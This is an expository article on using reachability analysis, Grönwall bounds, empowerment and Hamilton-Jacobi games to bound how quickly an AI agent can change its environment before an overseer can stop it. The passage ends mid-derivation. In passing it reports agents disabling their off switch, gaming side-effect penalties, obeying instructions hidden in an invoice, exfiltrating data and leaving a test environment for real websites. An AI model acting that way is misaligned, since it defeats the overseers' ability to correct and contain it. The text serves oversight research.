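# Reachability analysis for bounding how quickly an AI agent can change its environment

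## The question and the terms needed to state it

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for computing every state a system can reach from given starting points, under any input it might receive. It grew out of methods for checking digital designs. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) recounts that researchers began in the early 1980s to prove automatically that systems with discrete states meet their requirements, and in the 1990s extended the method to systems that change continuously. Engineers have since used it on power grids, robots and self-driving cars, among other systems.

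An AI agent can act faster than people can review what it does. The question reachability analysis would answer is whether anyone can prove how much the agent could change its environment before a person is able to stop it.

More human review is the obvious alternative to such a proof, but it has limits. A companion report on managing agents, published with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), says that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and that those who try tend to stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another just to keep the agent running, a habit known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human can even reduce safety, because every request uses up some of the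 reviewer's attention. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may also fail when an agent takes consequential actions that nobody can reverse.

A proven bound would be more useful than another approval prompt because it would give a number of seconds or actions within which the agent cannot cause the harm in question, whatever it does.

### Agents, overseers and the power to stop

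*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop. The model plans a next step, acts on its environment, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to an outside program to do something such as send a payment or delete a file.

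*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes the same loop in the language of control engineering. The model is a controller, like a thermostat, and the software it acts on is the system being controlled. Older methods are hard to apply to this controller because some of its actions, such as wiring a payment, are irreversible, and because the model is opaque and is replaced within months. An argument about how one particular model behaves therefore soon goes out of date.

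The overseer is anyone or anything that can halt or override the agent, such as a person at a screen or a program that revokes the agent's password.

"Oversight" often means something weaker than control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two, which laws and standards tend to conflate. Following the management literature, it defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", exercised before or during an event. Oversight is watching or reviewing, possibly with action later. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer and then reverses it is exercising oversight, which is enough if the reversal comes in time and costs little. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance, which is control with no human present.

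Oversight can prevent something only if it includes control, since an alarm about odd behaviour prevents nothing unless the person it alerts can step in. The European Union's AI Act does not keep the two terms separate. Its Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that people be able to override a system's output, which Manheim and Homewood would class as control. People must also be able to intervene in time. If an agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

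In a reachability calculation, the overseer always has some control over the state. Someone who only reads the logs does not appear in the equations, because nothing they do changes the state.

### State, action, dynamics and failure

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices from a bank account that holds €10,000. The bank accepts at most €1,000 per transfer and €2,500 per day, and transfers are final. A staff member can freeze the account.

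The state, written x, is everything about the agent's environment that the model keeps track of at one moment. (A "model" in this sense is the mathematical description, not the language model.) Three items are enough here: the balance, the total sent so far today, and whether the account is frozen. The agent's action, u, is the amount it asks to transfer, anything from zero to €1,000. The overseer's action, v, is to freeze the account or leave it alone. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and both actions:

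xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ)

For the bank account, f subtracts the transfer amount u from the balance and adds it to the day's total if the account is open, the overseer does not freeze it, and the transfer keeps the day's total within €2,500. Otherwise, f leaves both unchanged. Once the overseer freezes the account, it stays frozen.

A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from one series of choices on both sides. If the agent asks for €1,000 twice and nobody intervenes, the balance runs from 10,000 to 9,000 to 8,000. The failure set, F, contains the states that the system must never enter. If the company has to pay €5,000 in wages tomorrow, F might be every state with a balance below €5,000. People have to choose F, and the calculation does not account for any harm they leave out, such as a €900 payment to the wrong supplier in this example.

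The state must include the day's total because the dynamics can depend only on the present state and the actions. Without the total, two situations with the same balance could respond differently to the same request. Baheri and Wei face this problem with agents whose history is a long transcript. They replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or whether an irreversible call has already run. They then assume that, given those facts and the next action, the rest of the transcript would not help predict what happens next.

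In the control literature, a machine's controller usually defends against something outside the machine. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), for instance, makes the next state depend on the present state, the controller's action and an unknown but limited disturbance, and looks for the controller that copes best with the worst disturbance. When the danger comes from an AI agent, the agent takes the place of the disturbance and the overseer becomes the defender.

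A reachability model can treat time as continuous or as a series of steps. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses continuous time. The state follows a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u, v), in which one player pulls the system towards a target set and the other pulls it away. This suits aircraft and cars, but software agents act in steps, one tool call after another. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) studies step-by-step systems in which every step has the same length δ, so T steps last δT seconds. Tool calls have no such fixed length. Baheri and Wei count executed calls, so their bound covers a number of calls rather than a length of time. Twenty calls leave a person twenty minutes at one call a minute, but only two seconds at ten calls a second. Finding a bound in seconds therefore also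 requires knowing the fastest rate at which calls can go through.

The overseer's intervention latency, τ, is the delay before a response takes effect. The intervention window, W, is the longest delay at which the overseer can still keep the state out of F. The opening question can now be stated exactly as whether τ ≤ W.

### Why the agent's motives do not enter

The analysis covers every action available to the agent, so none of these definitions refers to what the agent wants. An agent that misreads an invoice, one that obeys instructions an attacker hid in the invoice and one that wants the money can all make only the transfers that the bank accepts, so a single calculation covers them. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, tried this approach with full-size cars. Two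 cars side by side, one controlled automatically and the other by a human, had to swap lanes. The automatic controller treated the human's driving as a disturbance and kept an escape manoeuvre open whatever the other car did next. It avoided collisions even when the other car behaved dangerously, whether through carelessness or with the intent to collide. Leung and colleagues thought a statistical model of human drivers would not have been enough on its own, partly because such a model may miss rare dangerous actions.

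Baheri and Wei's certificate also holds for every language model that acts through the same filter, so a company can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

The drawback is that the bound is no tighter for an agent that behaves well. The list of available actions also has to be complete, which is hard to ensure. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, argues for containing systems according to the paths that exist in them rather than their observed behaviour. In one test, Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application. A check of the paths through its code caught all eight, while the list of forbidden strings that previously guarded it caught two. Takashita also took an inventory of a coding agent's tools and found that, for five of ten effects, the agent could still produce the effect after every named tool for it was removed. It could do so through the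 shell, a command line from which it can run other programs. An analyst who counted only the named tools would have computed a bound for a weaker agent than the real one.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Under a worst-case guarantee, the state stays out of F up to time T whatever the agent does. A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper bound, usually written ε, on the chance of failure. The two differ when the environment itself is uncertain. Suppose the bank has a fraud filter that misses one bad transfer in a hundred. A worst-case analysis has to assume that the filter misses every time, while a probabilistic analysis can use the 1% miss rate. If the misses are independent, an agent that makes six attempts has about a 6% chance of getting at least one transfer through. With 500 attempts, the chance is above 99%, so a low failure rate per action keeps the overall risk low only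 if the number of actions is also limited.

Critics say the worst-case approach forbids too much. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) objects that it gives rare events the same weight as likely ones. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) reports a physical example in which a worst-case method failed to produce any safe controller. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that most work on safe control assumes known limits on disturbances, which engineers seldom have.

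These complaints are fair for wind or sensor noise, where someone can measure how often each disturbance occurs. They apply less to an agent's choices, because past frequencies are a poor guide to an agent that may be under attack today and run on a different model next month. Baheri and Wei therefore take the worst case over everything a permitted agent might do, and use probability only for how the environment responds. They estimate those probabilities from logs, since the environment's response doesn't depend on the model. For example, a file system deletes a file in the same way no matter which model sent the command.

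The guarantee contains two numbers. ε is the maximum chance of harm during a task, and δ is the chance that the logs were unrepresentative enough to make that maximum wrong. If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, then at least 95% of the time the procedure would produce a filter that limits any agent's chance of causing the harm to 1%. Statisticians call a guarantee of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

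### Over- and under-approximation

The exact set of reachable states can rarely be computed. Althoff and colleagues note that for many types of system, no algorithm can settle in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) say in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* that exact computation works only in rare special cases even for linear systems, which are comparatively simple. Analysts therefore compute approximations that err in a known direction. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones, while an under-approximation contains only reachable states, and perhaps not all of them.

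In the bank account example, suppose an analyst leaves the daily limit out of the model, so that every transfer of up to €1,000 goes through. After five transfers the model's lowest possible balance is €5,000, just outside F. The real account can reach only some of the states the model allows, so the analyst has proved that it is outside F too without working out the true set. After six transfers the model's lowest balance is €4,000, which is inside F, so the calculation raises an alarm. The alarm is false because the daily limit keeps the real balance at €7,500 or more. *Power System CBFs* (2026) calls a certificate of this kind "sound and one-sided", meaning that a clear result proves safety but an alarm may be false.

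Testing produces an under-approximation. Suppose staff run the agent a hundred times and never see more than €200 leave in one step. The lowest balance they observe after six steps is €8,800 or higher. They would have seen the same if the bank had no daily limit and the agent could have taken the account down to €4,000. For this reason, Akinwande and colleagues say that sampling cannot provide formal guarantees, though they acknowledge that industry relies on it because it copes with large systems. A bad run, however, proves that the failure can happen. Wetzlinger and colleagues therefore use both kinds of set. Their algorithm refines the two until the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, which proves safety, or the under-approximation contains one, which proves a violation.

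Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate a set of states depends on what the set describes. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that may lead to a given outcome, meaning at least one possible future reaches it, from states that must lead to it, meaning every possible future does. Any error in computing the states that may lead to failure has to make the set larger, so that no such state is missed. The set of states from which the overseer can still prevent failure has to err toward being too small, because an overseer who relied on too large a set could wait until it was too late.

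## How far an agent's influence can spread in a given time

### Forward reachable sets and tubes

The simplest reachability calculation starts from the present state and works forward. The forward reachable set after time t contains every state the system can be in at that moment, over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken up to then. The overseer does nothing in this calculation, because its purpose is to find out what the agent could do if nobody stepped in. For a system that starts in state x₀, the definition is:

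Reachₜ(x₀) = { x(t) : x(0) = x₀, and u(s) is an available action at every moment s from 0 to t }

In the bank account example, the balance can be anywhere from €9,000 to €10,000 after one request, €8,000 to €10,000 after two, and €7,500 to €10,000 after three. The daily limit then stops the set of reachable balances from growing until the next day.

The reachable tube over a period is the union of the forward reachable sets at every moment in it. A safety check needs the tube because the system must stay out of F the whole time. For the bank account, the final set already includes every balance in the tube, since the agent can reach any of those balances and then wait, and spent money never comes back. For a moving car, the final set can leave out states that are in the tube. If the car enters a junction after three seconds and has left it by five, the reachable set at five seconds doesn't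 include the car being in the junction, but the tube does. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) makes the related point that checking only widely spaced moments can miss what happens between them.

A forward set can also be too large to be useful. Leung and colleagues explain that it ignores the defender's ability to react, so over a long period it grows so large that a robot may find no path around it. Engineers therefore compute it for a short period and keep recomputing it. For an AI agent, a tube that touches F shows only that harm is possible if nobody intervenes, and the overseer might still have plenty of time to prevent it.

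Some roboticists shrink the forward reachable set by leaving out unlikely actions. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) considered a robot that shares a room with a walking person. The full set covers every direction the person could take, which forces the robot into long detours. They kept only the actions whose probability, according to a model of the person, was above a cut-off, and treated those as equally possible. The resulting set is smaller and does not depend on the exact probabilities, but it does not protect against actions below the cut-off.

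Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, describe a driving scenario in which another car made a U-turn that the model had not predicted. A tube built from the predicted actions gave no warning, and the cars collided. When Nakamura and Bansal widened the range of actions as soon as the predictions began to fail, the autonomous car detected the danger two seconds earlier and stopped in time. For an AI agent that may be under attack, it is safer to use the full set of possible actions.

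### Influence as a difference

A reachable set includes both the agent's effects and changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a standing order, which doesn't count towards the agent's daily limit, takes €3,000 in rent from the account at noon. By evening the balance could be as low as €4,500, but the agent can cause at most €2,500 of the fall.

To separate the two, let b(t) be the baseline, meaning the state the system would be in at time t without the agent. The agent's influence is the greatest distance it could put between the actual state and the baseline:

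influence at time t = the maximum, over all the agent's actions, of ‖x(t) − b(t)‖

The double bars stand for distance. If the state contains both money and files, someone has to decide how many euros count as much as one deleted file, and any bound on influence depends on that choice.

The choice of baseline also affects the agent's behavior. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several baselines for a penalty meant to train agents to avoid needless damage, testing them in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. One baseline was the state at the start of the task. In a world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, two of the three penalties tested with this baseline taught the agent to take the sushi off the belt. The customer would have permanently changed the starting state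 by eating the sushi, so the agent prevented it, even though the meal had nothing to do with its task.

Another baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. This solved the sushi problem but created another. In a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the belt. Under several of the penalties, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have done without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

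These odd behaviours arise because the agent is trained on the penalty. An overseer who only computes a bound does not reward the agent for a low number, and so can use the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. Restarting the comparison at every action would be misleading here, because ten transfers of €250 would each appear as a deviation of €250, although together they remove €2,500.

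"Doing nothing" can still be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car looks like no damage. Similarly, if a company's servers would fail without the agent that runs them, an outage the agent causes on purpose may not differ from the baseline.

### A bound on growth

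For a system that changes continuously, two numbers are enough to bound the agent's influence. M is the most the agent can add to the rate of change at any moment. L, the Lipschitz constant, describes how strongly the environment can amplify an existing difference. If two copies of the environment are a distance D apart and the agent does nothing further, the gap between them can widen at a rate of at most L × D.

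Let D(t) now be the distance between the actual state and the baseline. It starts at zero. From then on it can grow for two reasons: the agent pushes, which contributes at most M, and the environment amplifies the gap that is already there, which contributes at most L × D. So

dD/dt ≤ M + L·D

Multiplying by e^(−Lt) and rearranging gives

d/dt ( e^(−Lt) · D ) ≤ M · e^(−Lt)

and adding up both sides from time 0 to time t gives

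D(t) ≤ (M/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

This is a case of Grönwall's inequality, which dates from 1919. *The Gronwall Inequality* (Howard, 1998) gives a short proof of a more general version, in which the push can vary over time and the two copies can start apart. Mathlib, a library of proofs for the proof checker Lean, contains a machine-checked version in the same form, titled *Grönwall's inequality*.

Debt is an example that reaches the bound exactly. Suppose an agent borrows €1 million a year at 50% annual interest, compounded continuously. Then M = 1, L = 0.5, and after four years the debt is 2 × (e² − 1), or about €12.8 million. The agent borrowed €4 million of that, and the rest is interest. Without interest, L is zero and the bound becomes M × t. The table shows how quickly the bound changes with L.

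| L | Largest deviation after t = 4, when M = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 53.6 |
| 2 | 1,490 |

Doubling M only doubles the deviation, whereas doubling L from 1 to 2 multiplies it by almost 28.

Solving the formula for t gives a period during which the agent cannot have moved the state by more than a distance d:

t = (1/L) · ln(1 + L·d/M)

With M = 1 and L = 0.5, a deviation of 100 takes at least 7.9 units of time. Halving the agent's push, M, raises this minimum to 9.2, while halving the environment's amplification, L, raises it to 13.0. An overseer may therefore gain more time by slowing the processes that multiply the agent's effects than by weakening the agent itself. If F always stays at least d from the baseline, t is also a lower bound on the time to failure. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute that time more precisely.

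The bound can be far too pessimistic, because L measures how strongly the environment responds to a difference but not whether the response makes the difference larger or smaller. Suppose an agent can heat a room by one degree an hour, while the room loses half of any excess warmth each hour. The Lipschitz constant is again 0.5, so the formula allows a rise of 12.8 degrees after four hours. The actual rise is 1.7 degrees and never exceeds two. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing L with a logarithmic norm. The logarithmic norm can be negative, so the set that contains the reachable states can shrink as well as grow. For the room it is −0.5, which gives the correct rise of 1.7 degrees.

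The bound fails if the environment can jump. For example, correcting one character in a mistyped password can give an agent access to an administrator's account instead of an error message. No modest value of L covers such a case. These jumps are common in software, so counting steps makes more sense for software agents.

### Counting steps on a network

Reachability analysis can treat the environment as a graph. Each node is something the agent could affect, such as a computer, an account or a person, and a link joins two nodes if influence can pass from one to the other in a single step. After k steps, the agent can have affected only the nodes within k links of its starting point.

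If an agent starts in the middle of a long line of nodes, its influence can spread by one node in each direction per step, so after six steps it has reached at most 1 + 2 × 6 = 13 nodes. If each node instead passes influence on to ten new ones, the total after six steps is 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111. A square grid, where each node has four neighbours, falls between the two.

| Steps | Line | Square grid | Ten new nodes from each |
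|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 111 |
| 4 | 9 | 41 | 11,111 |
| 6 | 13 | 85 | 1,111,111 |

The agent is equally capable in every column, so only the connections between nodes determine how much further its influence spreads during a delay. If the overseer responds at step seven instead of six, the agent reaches two more nodes on the line but ten million more in the last column. The number of links per node therefore affects the rate of spread much as L does in the continuous formula.

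These counts are over-approximations, since influence may not pass along every link, and growth on any real network stops when the agent runs out of new nodes. The speed of spread on real networks has to be measured. The counts are also of nodes rather than states. If the agent can choose separately whether to alter each of 13 nodes, the network has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible states.

### Empowerment

Researchers had already proposed a measure of an agent's control based on the number of states it can bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a general account of why animals prefer situations that leave them with many options. They treated the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could send through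 its actions to its own sensors n steps later:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions, of I(actions; later sensor reading)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the sensor reading reveals about the actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that if every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can reach. In their maze example, an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five moves allow 3,125 sequences, but many end in the same place. On an open floor the agent can reach 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a long, straight corridor it can reach only six, which gives 2.6 bits.

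Empowerment is therefore close to the size of a forward reachable set, but it includes only what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately. Under their definition, a person has no control over a neuron if they never sense the result of its firing, even if a surgeon can see it fire. An overseer also needs to count effects the agent can't perceive. If the agent in the bank example could send transfers but never see the balance or a receipt, its empowerment would be zero even as money left the account.

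Counting states also doesn't measure how serious the possible loss is. The agent can send between €0 and €2,500 in one day, so in whole euros it can produce 2,501 different balances. If the account is fully observed, this gives the agent 11.3 bits of empowerment whether the account holds €10,000 or €2,500, even though in the second case it can take all the money.

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapted the idea of empowerment to agents that browse websites and call tools. Counting states fails there because the same state can be worded in many ways. They trained a small network to recognise when descriptions meant the same thing, and estimated from recorded runs how much knowing each action helped predict later states.

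One experiment required agents to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a shop's administration panel. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. The average empowerment estimate was 0.15 bits for typing a valid password and −0.11 bits for typing an invalid one. (True empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative value reflects estimation error.) The method identified a small action that opened up much of the environment, though nobody had specified that passwords matter.

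Other high scores had less to do with control. In customer-service tasks for a retailer, where every model nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made invalid tool calls and received a wide variety of error messages. On tasks involving a copy of Reddit, one model's score rose because it left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its runs. An overseer would want to know about this, but could not tell from the score alone whether a model had left the test environment or worked skilfully on the task.

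Even a perfect estimate of this kind could not be a bound, because it comes from recorded runs, which, like all tests, leave out what the agent could have done but did not. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment misses indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues studied what an agent's actions rule out rather than what the agent can do next. They began with a simpler penalty based on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act received the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more.

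Relative reachability instead compares the actual state with the baseline across every possible state s:

d = (1/N) · Σ max( R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0 )

N is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can ever reach s and 0 if it cannot, so d is the fraction of all states that were reachable from the baseline and no longer are. Another version gives a lower R to states that take longer to reach.

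In a gridworld where a box blocked the way, the simpler penalty let the agent push the box into a corner, where it could never be moved again. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and pushed the box to a place where it could still move it. If an action makes one state unreachable but another reachable, the number of reachable states stays the same, and so does empowerment. Relative reachability still penalizes the loss, because newly reachable states don't offset lost ones.

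The scale still barely distinguishes large effects from much larger ones. In a room with a hundred vases, each either intact or broken, breaking one rules out half of the possible combinations, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second brings d to 0.75, and breaking ten brings it to 0.999, almost the same as breaking all hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, but someone would then have to decide which states matter.

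The measure has other weaknesses as a tool for oversight. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch, using inaction as the baseline. Agents penalised only for lost states disabled the switch, because staying on kept more states within reach and so registered no loss. R also describes what the agent can reach, whereas an overseer needs to know what people can restore. Krakovna and colleagues considered the exact calculation impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld because it compares every pair of states.

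### Why the size of the set does not measure danger

Suppose an agent can write anything to a one-megabyte scratch file that no other program reads and that the system wipes every night. One write command can produce any of 2^8,000,000 different contents, which gives the agent eight million bits of empowerment if it can read the file back. The agent is very powerful when measured by the number of states it can reach, even though none of those states harms anyone.

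An agent might have only the power to delete the sole copy of the key to a hospital's encrypted records. It can reach two states, one with the key and one without, so its empowerment is one bit, and it affects a single node on a graph. But if it deletes the key, the hospital permanently loses its records.

Relative reachability does better on this pair. It is zero for the scratch file, since the agent can always rewrite the contents, and 0.5 for the key, since deleting it puts one of the two states out of reach. But it would also be 0.5 if the agent deleted the only copy of last week's lunch menu. The measure shows that the loss is permanent, but only people can specify that the records matter and the menu does not.

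That information belongs in the failure set. A bound on influence becomes a safety guarantee only when combined with the distance between the baseline and F, and that distance can change even if the agent does nothing. An agent that can remove €2,500 from the account leaves enough for the wages on an ordinary day, but on the day the rent goes out, removing that amount takes the balance below €5,000 and into F. In the hospital example, the agent can reach F from the start with a single command, so slowing its spread across the network would not protect the records.

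## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the time to failure

An overseer only needs to know whether an agent could cause a failure that nobody could prevent, not everything the agent could do. A forward reachable set is an indirect way to find this out, because it covers only one starting state and leaves out the overseer's responses.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the failure set, F, to find every state from which the agent can force entry into F within a given time, whatever the overseer does. Those states make up the backward reachable tube. Programmers use the same idea to solve chess endgames. They begin with every checkmate, then mark the positions from which one player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on. A program can then look up any position. An overseer could likewise compute the tube in advance and check only whether the present state is inside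 it.

### Games of pursuit

The method grew out of military research. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs worked on guided missiles in the aviation industry before moving in 1948 to the RAND Corporation, a research institute then largely concerned with military problems (University of St Andrews, *Rufus Philip Isaacs*). *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* traces the first sketch of the theory to a RAND paper of November 1951, *Games of pursuit*. In *Differential Games II*, Isaacs (1954) examined how to define a differential game, in which two players simultaneously steer a system whose motion follows a differential equation. According to Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, other researchers largely ignored this work until Isaacs published a book on it in 1965.

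Isaacs called a chase a game of kind when the question is whether the pursuer can catch the evader, and a game of degree when the question is how long the capture takes. In a game of kind, a boundary called the barrier separates states where the pursuer can force a capture from states where the evader can always escape. Here the agent is the pursuer, the overseer is the evader, and capture is entry into F.

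A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a state is to the barrier, which makes it awkward to compute with. Bansal and colleagues describe the usual remedy, the level-set method, which instead uses a number whose sign gives the answer. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that this number solves a particular partial differential equation, which relates the number's rates of change over time and across the state.

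### The margin and the value function

Suppose an agent controls the motor of a cart that stands at rest 100 metres from a wall. The motor can accelerate the cart towards the wall at up to 2 m/s². The overseer controls a brake that can slow it by up to 4 m/s², and the motor can keep pushing while the brake is on. The brake can also hold the cart still, but cannot push it backwards. The state consists of the distance to the wall, y, and the speed towards it, s. While the cart is moving towards the wall, the dynamics are

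dy/dt = −s and ds/dt = u − v, with u between 0 and 2 and v between 0 and 4

F contains every state in which the cart has reached the wall, so y ≤ 0.

The method starts with a margin function, which is positive outside F and zero or negative inside it. The usual choice is the distance to F, which for the cart is y.

The second is the value function, V. Fix a final time, t₁. V(x, t) is the smallest margin that the system reaches between now and t₁ if the overseer acts to keep that margin as large as possible and the agent acts to make it as small as possible:

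V(x, t) = min over the agent's strategies, max over the overseer's actions, of the smallest margin between t and t₁

V uses the smallest margin rather than the final one because a system can enter F and leave again, like the car that crosses the junction.

### Working backwards

The calculation is easiest to see when time runs in steps. At the last step nobody has any moves left, so V equals the margin. One step earlier, the smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one still to come:

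V(x) now = min{ margin(x), max over v, min over u, of V(f(x, u, v)) at the next step }

Repeating this gives V at every earlier step. This technique, called dynamic programming, works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the system got there. Isaacs called this the "tenet of transition", but it is better known as Bellman's principle of optimality, as Bernhard notes. If each side has two possible actions, there are about a trillion ways to play twenty steps, but dynamic programming compares only four pairs of actions for each state at each step.

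For software agents, which act one call at a time, this formula is enough. In the bank account example, the overseer can freeze the account in the same step as a transfer, so the balance never has to fall further. V therefore equals the margin everywhere, and the tube is no larger than F. The cart is harder to protect because it keeps moving after the overseer brakes.

To get the continuous version, let each step last a very short time, h. The state moves by about h × f during the step, so V changes by about

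h × ( ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f )

Here ∂V/∂t is how fast V changes with the clock if the state stays the same. The gradient, ∇V, lists how fast V changes with each part of the state, and ∇V·f multiplies each of those rates by the speed at which that part is moving and adds up the results. Putting this into the step-by-step formula gives

V = min{ margin, V + h × ( ∂V/∂t + H ) }, where H = max over v, min over u, of ∇V·f

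Subtracting V from both sides leaves zero on the left. The factor h is positive, so it does not affect whether the smaller of the two terms is zero, and it drops out:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, margin − V } = 0, with V = margin at time t₁

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, and H is the Hamiltonian. Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) gives a full proof for a more general problem, in which one player tries to reach one set while avoiding another.

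The term margin − V cannot be negative because the smallest margin from now on can't be larger than the margin now. If the term is positive, the worst moment is still to come, and ∂V/∂t + H must be zero. This means V stays constant as long as both sides play their best.

If margin − V is zero, the worst moment is the present, as with a cart rolling away from the wall. The cart's margin is growing, so ∂V/∂t + H is positive, but V cannot rise above the present margin. Without this cap, an overseer could count a system as safe even though it passed through F and left again. According to *MADR* (2025), the inequality ensures that a state that enters the failure set stays marked as unsafe for all earlier times.

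Mitchell and colleagues reached the same result by a different route. They imagined that the agent could freeze the whole system at any moment. An agent that brought the state into F could then hold it there until t₁, so checking the final margin would be enough. Their equation is

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, H } = 0

When H is positive, the agent does better by freezing the system than by letting the margin recover, so H has no effect. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) gives both forms and notes that they are equivalent when V starts equal to the margin function, as it does here.

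V may have creases where the gradient does not exist. Suppose the overseer can steer a vehicle to the left or right of an obstacle. If the vehicle is heading straight for the middle, both directions are equally good, and V has a crease there. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions, which handle creases by widening what counts as a solution to such an equation. Bernhard considers them the major later innovation in the theory of differential games.

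### Why the agent gets to react

In H, the maximum over v comes before the minimum over u, so the overseer commits to an action first and the agent chooses its own knowing what the overseer chose.

Which side commits first can decide the outcome. Suppose an agent can send stolen data out through either of two network connections, and the overseer can block only one at a time. If the overseer has to commit first, the agent sends the data through the other connection. The overseer can prevent this when the agent has to commit first, by blocking the connection it chose.

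The agent's advantage is limited because it may use only non-anticipative strategies. A strategy is a rule that sets the agent's actions based on the overseer's. It is non-anticipative if, whenever two sequences of overseer actions are identical up to some moment, the agent's responses are also identical up to that moment. The agent can react instantly to what the overseer is doing, but it cannot exploit decisions the overseer has not yet made.

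In the definition of V, the agent chooses each action after seeing the overseer's. This is true even though the minimum over the agent's strategies comes first, because a strategy specifies how the agent will react to anything the overseer does.

Mitchell and colleagues gave the attacking side this advantage on purpose, since the set of dangerous states should err towards being too large. It would be more realistic to assume that each side sees only the current state, but that is harder to turn into an equation. V is never higher under non-anticipative strategies than under the realistic assumption, so using them can't make the calculation miss a dangerous state. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) states the same relation in terms of sets. If an attacker can win from a state when the defender gets to react, it can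 also win from that state when it gets to react instead.

For many machines the order makes no difference, a property known as Isaacs' condition. It holds whenever the dynamics are the sum of one part that depends on u and another that depends on v, as they are for the cart. The Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the agent's advantage in other cases as small. That may be true of vehicles, but the advantage decides the outcome in the example of the two connections. Choices in software are often all or nothing, so someone analysing it can't assume that the order is unimportant.

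### Safe states, doomed states and the best response

If V is positive, the overseer can keep the system out of F until t₁ whatever the agent does. If V is zero or negative, the agent can force a failure by t₁. The backward reachable tube is therefore the set of states where V ≤ 0.

For the cart, the overseer does best to brake fully and the agent to accelerate fully. The cart then slows by 4 − 2 = 2 m/s² and stops after s/2 seconds, having travelled s²/4 metres. If t₁ is late enough for the cart to stop, its smallest distance from the wall is

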